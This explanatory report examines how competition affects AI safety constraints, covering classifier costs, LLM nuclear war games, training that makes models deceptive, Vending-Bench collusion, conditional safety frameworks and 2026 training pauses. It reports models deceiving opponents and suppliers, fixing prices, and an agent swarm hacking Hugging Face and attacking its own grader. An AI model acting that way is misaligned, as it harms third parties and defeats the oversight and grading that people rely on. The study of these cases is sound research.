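Anthropic has published figures on the effects of one safeguard, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These smaller AI models read what a user asks and what Claude answers, and stop the exchange if it looks like help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

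A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a version that needs much less computing. It first runs a simple check on signals that the main model already produces as it writes, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. It used about a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate version, which had used about 50% more than the original. If the original added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new system adds roughly 1%. It was also harder to defeat. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding one method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

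The argument that unrestrained competitors win starts from the premise that a constraint takes away something useful. A company that dropped the 2025 filter would have needed about a fifth less computing to serve the same customers, which could matter in a price war. Dropping the 2026 filter would save about 1%. When research reduces the computing a constraint needs by this much, competitors have less reason to abandon it.

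However, a low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. A rate of 0.05% is one conversation in 2,000. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from a laboratory biologist, and all the refusals fall on biologists. The filter would then refuse half of their conversations. Most customers would notice nothing, but a company hoping to sell to drug developers would have a serious problem. The real distribution is probably less extreme, and some of the refused conversations may have come from people who wanted a weapon.

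Unlike a filter, which works from outside the model, safety training changes the model itself and could make it worse at other things. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This training lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, though mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss. That result is too old to show how much reasoning or coding ability today's models lose. The loss is also hard to isolate, because developers train for safety, helpfulness and skill together and seldom release a version without the safety training.

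### Nuclear crises between models

Constraints can also put an AI system at a disadvantage if rivals exploit them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced what it would do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

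| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 79% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself, but the last column includes them.)

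At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, mostly in limited strikes on military targets. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the enemy.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved like the restrained actor in the selection argument. It used nuclear weapons in only 17% of these games, usually did what it had announced, and lost every game against another model. Its opponents learned to expect restraint and pushed harder. Claude was more deceptive. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but it went further than announced in most of its more aggressive moves.

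Deadlines reversed the results. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won three quarters of them. In one game with a limit of 20 turns, Gemini had concluded from GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour that GPT-5.2's threats were bluffs. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes. This resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a known last round removes the threat of later punishment. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that they had to consider all options. The deadline may therefore explain only part of the change.

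Three attacks reached the highest level, all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but the game replaced it with a more aggressive one, as it sometimes did to simulate accidents. A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that one of the study's charts counts these accidents as GPT-5.2's behaviour, though Payne's text distinguishes them from the model's choices.

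The scoring is a more serious problem. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side won once it was far enough ahead. If neither side got that far, the one ahead at the end won. Threats against cities gained little territory unless either side had already used a smaller nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but killing civilians did not count against the winner.

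The second premise, that using the forbidden option gives an advantage, was therefore built into the rules. A model could gain ground only by being more aggressive than its opponent. The tournament can show which models exploited this, but not whether aggression would help in a real crisis.

A different scoring rule would have produced a different winner. If a model gained one point for each win and lost one point for each game in which it used nuclear weapons, the rates in the table would give Claude an average of −0.19 points per game, GPT-5.2 −0.14 and Gemini −0.45. A model that never used nuclear weapons and lost every game would score zero and come first. The models might have played differently under that rule.

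The game included repetition and a kind of reputation. Each side could see its opponent's last five announcements and actions, and received reminders of major betrayals for longer. This hurt GPT-5.2, because its record showed opponents that they could attack it safely. But no reputation carried over from one game to the next. The stories mentioned allies who were watching, but those allies could not intervene or impose a penalty.

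Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier run a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a similar result. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models cooperated often and did disastrously against hostile opponents. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. In both tournaments, OpenAI's models lost heavily when they kept holding back against aggressive opponents. Those losses are weaker evidence about how models would fare if they held back only while their opponents did.

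### What happens without an order to win

Researchers disagree about why the models were so aggressive. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training data is the cause. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to back down or accept a defeat.

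Two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the war games themselves lead AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when the researchers gave Red extra nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

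This counts against the idea that training data alone makes models escalate, since the data stayed the same. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu as Payne's did, so the menu may also have affected the results. Free-form moves need a referee, and Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model decides what a move leads to, its rulings can themselves cause escalation.

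In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a government should do in 76 crises, with no opponent to beat. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. Recommendations to strike were much rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro made them most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, while the 1.9% is a share of single answers, so the two are not directly comparable. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would contain at least one. The models still seem to have chosen nuclear strikes less often without a contest, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 1.9% and 95%.

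The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Scale AI, which helped build the test, reports in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. A model may therefore show restraint in one test but not in the next, even if the situation is identical.

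The wording of prompts also affects how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about who controls Greenland, in which all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the prompts encouraged them to think in terms of coercion and much less when the prompts emphasized norms.

A change of wording can even make restraint beneficial. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated more when the instructions described the game in moral terms, and pairs earned more on average, although the payoffs were the same. A tournament that recorded only which player finished ahead would not show this gain, because cooperation helps both players.

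In all these experiments, a person wrote the instructions. A company under pressure might make a model less restrained by telling it to win, without retraining it.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

Companies also train models on results, and this can wear away a constraint that nobody meant to drop. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, took their title from the same image of destructive competition that Alexander used. They trained language models to do better at selling products, winning elections and attracting attention on social media, all in simulation. The models improved, and they also became less honest:

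| Task | Gain | Changes in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to where the models started, so even the largest could reflect a small absolute increase. If 2% of posts had contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6% would bring the figure to just under 6%.

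The study compares models before and after the same training, which is an advantage over contests between different companies' models. It is good evidence that rewarding success can produce deception, but weaker evidence that the deception caused the success. Training may also have made the messages clearer or livelier, which could explain why they won over the audience. To find out, researchers would need to train a second copy for the same goal while penalizing lies, and see how much of the gain disappeared.

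The measures also favour deception because they count only what works at the moment of choice. A real customer who feels cheated can return the product, warn friends or go to a regulator, and none of that would show up in a count of first sales. The results are therefore a better guide to one-off sales and anonymous posts than to businesses that depend on repeat customers.

Earlier work had found a similar conflict in text-based adventure games. In MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, agents trained only to collect points tended to treat other characters worse, though agents could also be steered towards better behaviour.

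### Diplomacy and vending machines

The board game Diplomacy seems to reward lying, because its seven players negotiate in private, reveal their moves at the same time, and don't have to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played anonymously in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. Payne notes that research on such programs found both impressive negotiating and a troubling tendency to deceive. But an earlier program had reached a superhuman level in a version of the game without communication, where it could not lie. Good planning therefore accounts for much of a program's strength, and Cicero's results don't show how many more games it won by deceiving other players.

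Business simulations run longer and offer more ways to cheat. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. It is scored on its final bank balance and told to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

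In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, Futurism reported. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the same Arena. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. This is the clearest case of an honest model beating a dishonest one, but the account comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which made GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may also have won because it was better at business.

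Andon Labs has since run the Arena with newer models. The single-player scores help separate general business skill from the way a model treats its rivals:

| Contest and model | Balance in the Arena | Balance when playing alone | Reported misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| July 2026: Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 | Agreed to fix prices |
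| July 2026: Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | – | Agreed to fix prices |
| September 2026: GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| September 2026: Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |

The July balances come from TechFeed. TechCrunch's account of that contest, which Reece (2026) quotes, describes a betrayal by GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models were paying $1.50 for a bottle of drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then sold at $2.14 for the chance to take their customers.

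Breaking its price agreement with rivals may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned less than Opus 5 when each played alone but finished ahead of it in the Arena. The lead was only about $400, however, and single-player balances vary by more than that from run to run. Human pseudonyms also hid which model ran each machine, so a model could not carry a reputation for cheating into its next contest. The agreement was a way of overcharging customers, and the model that broke it charged them less.

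In September the models did not collude, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. It had also earned far more than the other two when each played alone, so it probably won because it was better at running the business. Because no honest model competed, the results can't show whether one would have lost.

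A fairer test would enter two copies of the same model and forbid only one to lie. Andon Labs could then run it again with suppliers who stop dealing with anyone who cheats them, and see whether the honest copy does better.

Even the best models could earn much more through ordinary competence. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra, which leads the single-player ranking, averaged about $15,500 in the simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI.

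## Promises that depend on what competitors do

An AI company that fears falling behind careless rivals can make a conditional commitment, promising to take a precaution as long as its rivals do too. Governments wrote both conditional and unconditional commitments into treaties long before AI companies had safety frameworks, and some of the conditions worked better than others.

### Conditions in the laws of war

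The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare bound its members only towards each other, and "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Under this all-parties clause, one small country could release every great power in a war. Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified the convention when the First World War began, so strictly speaking it bound nobody. Both sides still accused each other of breaking the Hague rules, most of which repeated a convention of 1899. The 1899 declaration against gas shells would similarly lapse once a non-member joined either side. The United States, which had refused to sign it, entered the war in April 1917, but by then both sides had been using gas for two years.

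The clause protected states from having to obey rules that an enemy could ignore. But it depended on which countries had ratified a convention, regardless of how their armies behaved. Governments left it out of the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, so an outsider's entry into a war no longer freed the members from their duties to each other. At Nuremberg, German defendants argued that the Hague rules had not applied in the Second World War because several countries in the war had never joined the Hague convention. The judges answered that by 1939 the rules had become customary law, which binds all states.

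The reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead depended on conduct, releasing a state from its promise only after an enemy or an enemy's ally had used gas. Because the exception covered allies, Britain's reservation would have allowed it to use gas on Germany if Italy had used gas in 1941. The United States, which ratified the Protocol only in 1975, reserved the right to answer gas with gas but made no such exception for biological weapons.

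The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons unconditionally, and members can't attach reservations. A member can leave on 90 days' notice, but only if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States had wanted to keep the option of answering a chemical attack in kind, but gave it up in 1991, during the negotiations. It could still respond with other weapons. In return for accepting the ban, members got inspections to check that the others had destroyed their stocks.

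### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. Anthropic said that more dangerous models would require stronger safeguards, and that it would pause if it could not put these in place in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

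These promises always had an exception, and it grew. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, trace the changes in two papers: Williams, Dreksler and colleagues' *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Version | Main promise | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government |
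| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, publish safety goals and regular risk reports | Anthropic promises stronger measures only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |

The 2024 exception was in a footnote. Using it would also require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, though many people had thought the promise to pause was binding.

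Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defends the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepts that it was easy to get a different impression. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

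### Why Anthropic changed it

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It promised to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies did. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective-action problem, in which each party would lose by acting alone although all would gain by acting together. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the company said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME he didn't feel it made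 sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a research organization, had judged the highest level of security against state spies in its own ranking "currently not possible".

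By Anthropic's own account, it abandoned its promise at least partly because of competitive pressure. No rival had yet done what the company feared, but it wrote that the situation, which "has not yet arisen", looked likely enough to prepare for. A government with a reservation to the Geneva Protocol had to wait until an enemy used gas, while Anthropic changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. It kept the safeguards it had found practical to build and dropped the promise that could have stopped it from releasing products.

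### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In mid-November Anthropic's policy page had no entry later than an August risk report, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, so this was apparently still the current version. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

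| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does so |
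| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic uses in its own argument. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. If it justified going ahead largely by the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve the risk report.

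Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on how far AI has automated AI research. A model can reach the threshold if progress runs at twice its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of AI. Suppose computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it was uncertain. Anthropic may therefore soon be in the scenario where it leads, but only if no competitor is also close to the threshold. In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's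 lead will probably be less than a month. In that case the promise would delay its models by a few weeks at most.

A company can also hold back without promising to. When readers asked for clearer wording in version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). However, a competitor could not have relied on the pause when making its plans.

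### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's provision, introduced that April, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and share information showing that its own safeguards were still more protective than the other developer's.

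This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But staying ahead of the rival is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could reduce its own to 91% and still be more protective, although nine times as many dangerous requests would succeed. The provision would prevent this only if OpenAI considered the increase in risk meaningful.

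Google DeepMind had no such provision in 2024. In February 2025 it wrote that it might adopt its safety protocols only if other organizations adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that sentence. It still said that some measures would do little for society unless the whole industry took them. It also reserved the right to reduce security for a model if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker protection.

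### The case for conditional promises

A promise that a company won't keep protects nobody. Williams and Freund consider what Anthropic could have done if it had reached a dangerous threshold without the required safeguards. It could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception to its promise. Using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

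A strict promise can also discourage a company from admitting that a model is dangerous, because the admission would force it to pause. Anthropic's November filing fits this argument, since the company declared that it had met a major threshold after its policy stopped requiring a pause at that point. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, so the policy change may not explain the disclosure.

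Anthropic argues that a lone pause would hand the lead to careless developers. This assumes that those developers would stay careless once they were ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that insisted on complete safety lost the race but made disaster less likely, because its rival no longer had to take such large risks to win. Anthropic's assumption may be true of some companies and not others, and a pause would help most if the rival had been cutting its precautions only to keep up.

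### The case against them

Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would also have shown that it took the danger seriously, and might have led governments to act. A risk report that calls the danger too high but justifies a release anyway would attract less attention. (They add that they had never thought a pause very likely.)

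They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that pledges to pause had weakened. This is consistent with that worry, but the companies may have been responding to the same competition rather than copying Anthropic. Their safety frameworks were not strong before the change either. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries, and none got more than 35%.

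The old policy also began with strict requirements, which Anthropic might relax if rivals were careless. The new one begins with weaker requirements, and Anthropic will add stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two companies each promise to use a burdensome safeguard unless the other refuses to. Both will use it, and neither will have grounds to stop. If each instead promises to use it once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever using it. The Hague clause had the same weakness, because it bound nobody in a war until every belligerent had joined.

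### Judging a rival's safeguards

Companies justify lowering their safeguards after a rival does by arguing that this hardly changes the total risk. Williams and colleagues break this claim into three judgements: that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would add little risk. If a company had an independent 80% chance of getting each judgement right, it would get all three right only about half the time.

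Companies struggle to make even the first judgement about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't determine whether the model needed them. In August 2026 it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the confidential version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. If specialists with confidential data can't settle the question, a rival relying on press releases and published test scores is unlikely to do better.

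Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and different methods may protect equally well. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to underrate its rival's precautions.

Even if a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, a second such model can add to the harm. A terrorist may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining the two. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

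Williams and colleagues warn that standards could fall suddenly if one company drops its safeguards and the others follow, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for all. Standards could also fall gradually, as companies make small changes that each seem harmless. Ten successive 5% increases in risk would raise the total by more than 60%, even if every company had measured its own increase correctly.

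Courts might discourage this. Williams and colleagues compare the AI companies to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker over his career. Exposure at any two is enough to make him ill, so each mine could say that he would have become ill even without working there. Some courts would still hold every mine liable. An AI company that had installed a safeguard against a danger would also find it hard to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

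The reservations to the Geneva Protocol depended on an event, an enemy's use of gas, which an army can usually detect. The army may not know who gave the order or whether the release was an accident, as at Anzio, but soldiers fall ill and laboratories can test the soil. Weak safeguards at a rival AI company may cause no visible harm until somebody exploits them, so a company whose promise depends on its rivals' safeguards may have to guess whether they are weak.

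Some weaknesses are easier to observe than others. Anyone can test a model whose parameters are public, and outsiders can check what a commercial model refuses to do. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Such tests reveal much less about whether a company could stop a thief from copying its model, or what its employees can do with unreleased versions.

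## AI companies between racing and slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. Anthropic backed a pause only if several leading developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but argued again that this would mostly hand the lead to rivals (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). OpenAI wrote in a report that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

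By early September, both companies had paused some of their training without waiting for anyone else. They had also kept improving their models faster than in any earlier year, so neither racing nor restraint alone describes their conduct.

### Attacks by AI agents and the first pauses

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

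The signatures are useful evidence that competition is strong, because they come from people who feel the pressure. But some of the signers could have ordered their own companies to slow down, and competition is a convenient explanation for not doing so. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

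SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) recounts that in the same month several OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei says a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. In his description, some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work. The attack did little economic damage. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake left the tests connected to the internet.

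On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. The company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much other work on Astra had to wait until staff could move it to more secure systems.

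Forkast slightly overstated this when it called it the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. OpenAI described holding back a planned run, not interrupting one.

The new precautions were expensive. OpenAI now monitors its models' internal activity and actions during training and testing, and expects staff to stop the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the monitored models do. Anthropic's filter for weapons questions adds roughly 1% to the cost of answering customers. The two figures measure different kinds of work, but they suggest that containing agents during development costs much more than filtering customers' questions.

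Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that in early September Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a temporary pause in some advanced training.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because both companies had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other businesses can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers, and OpenAI could hardly keep training models capable of dangerous hacking in systems they might break out of. OpenAI had also released Astra and an improved version by November, so the precautions did not keep it off the market for long.

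### A plan to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He wrote that AI had since begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

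His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuous access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
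3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit the speed of anyone's research. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The endorsements are evidence that many leaders would prefer a slower race if their rivals slowed too. But they were easy to give and don't commit anyone to slowing down first.

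### Why inspectors inside companies matter

Amodei presents evaluators embedded in AI companies as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They could let rivals see whether a company is restraining itself, as Swiss and Red Cross visits to prison camps let warring countries see how the enemy treated prisoners.

The prisoner game suggests how reliable such inspection has to be. At δ = 0.8, steady restraint is worth 15. Suppose one side cheats secretly and gets 5 a month until the other side finds out. If the chance of discovery each month is q, and the cheat gets 1 a month after discovery, cheating is worth

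(5 + 4q) / (0.2 + 0.8q)

This exceeds 15 unless q, the chance of discovery, is at least 25%. If cheating brings 9 a month instead of 5, q has to be at least 75%. A rival who relies on press releases is unlikely to detect cheating that often, but someone who works inside the company and can talk to its staff might.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. METR published two reports on the company on 5 November, an early test of outside access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR reached an unflattering conclusion two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which is a good sign that an invited evaluator can publish bad news. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their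 models.

Evaluators can help a limit survive, but they can't impose one. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors represent the state and can order a bank to change what it does. The evaluator METR has no such power and works at Anthropic by invitation. A company planning to cheat could restrict its evaluators' access, but doing so would warn its rivals.

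Inspecting only one company also does little for reciprocity. If Anthropic admits inspectors and OpenAI does not, OpenAI can check on Anthropic's restraint but Anthropic can't check on OpenAI's. Each company would need evaluators the other trusts, and they would have to publish enough for a rival to judge the pace of research without revealing the inspected company's secrets.

### The White House accord

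The companies came closest to a joint commitment on 29 September, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open whether the steps should later become law.

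The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
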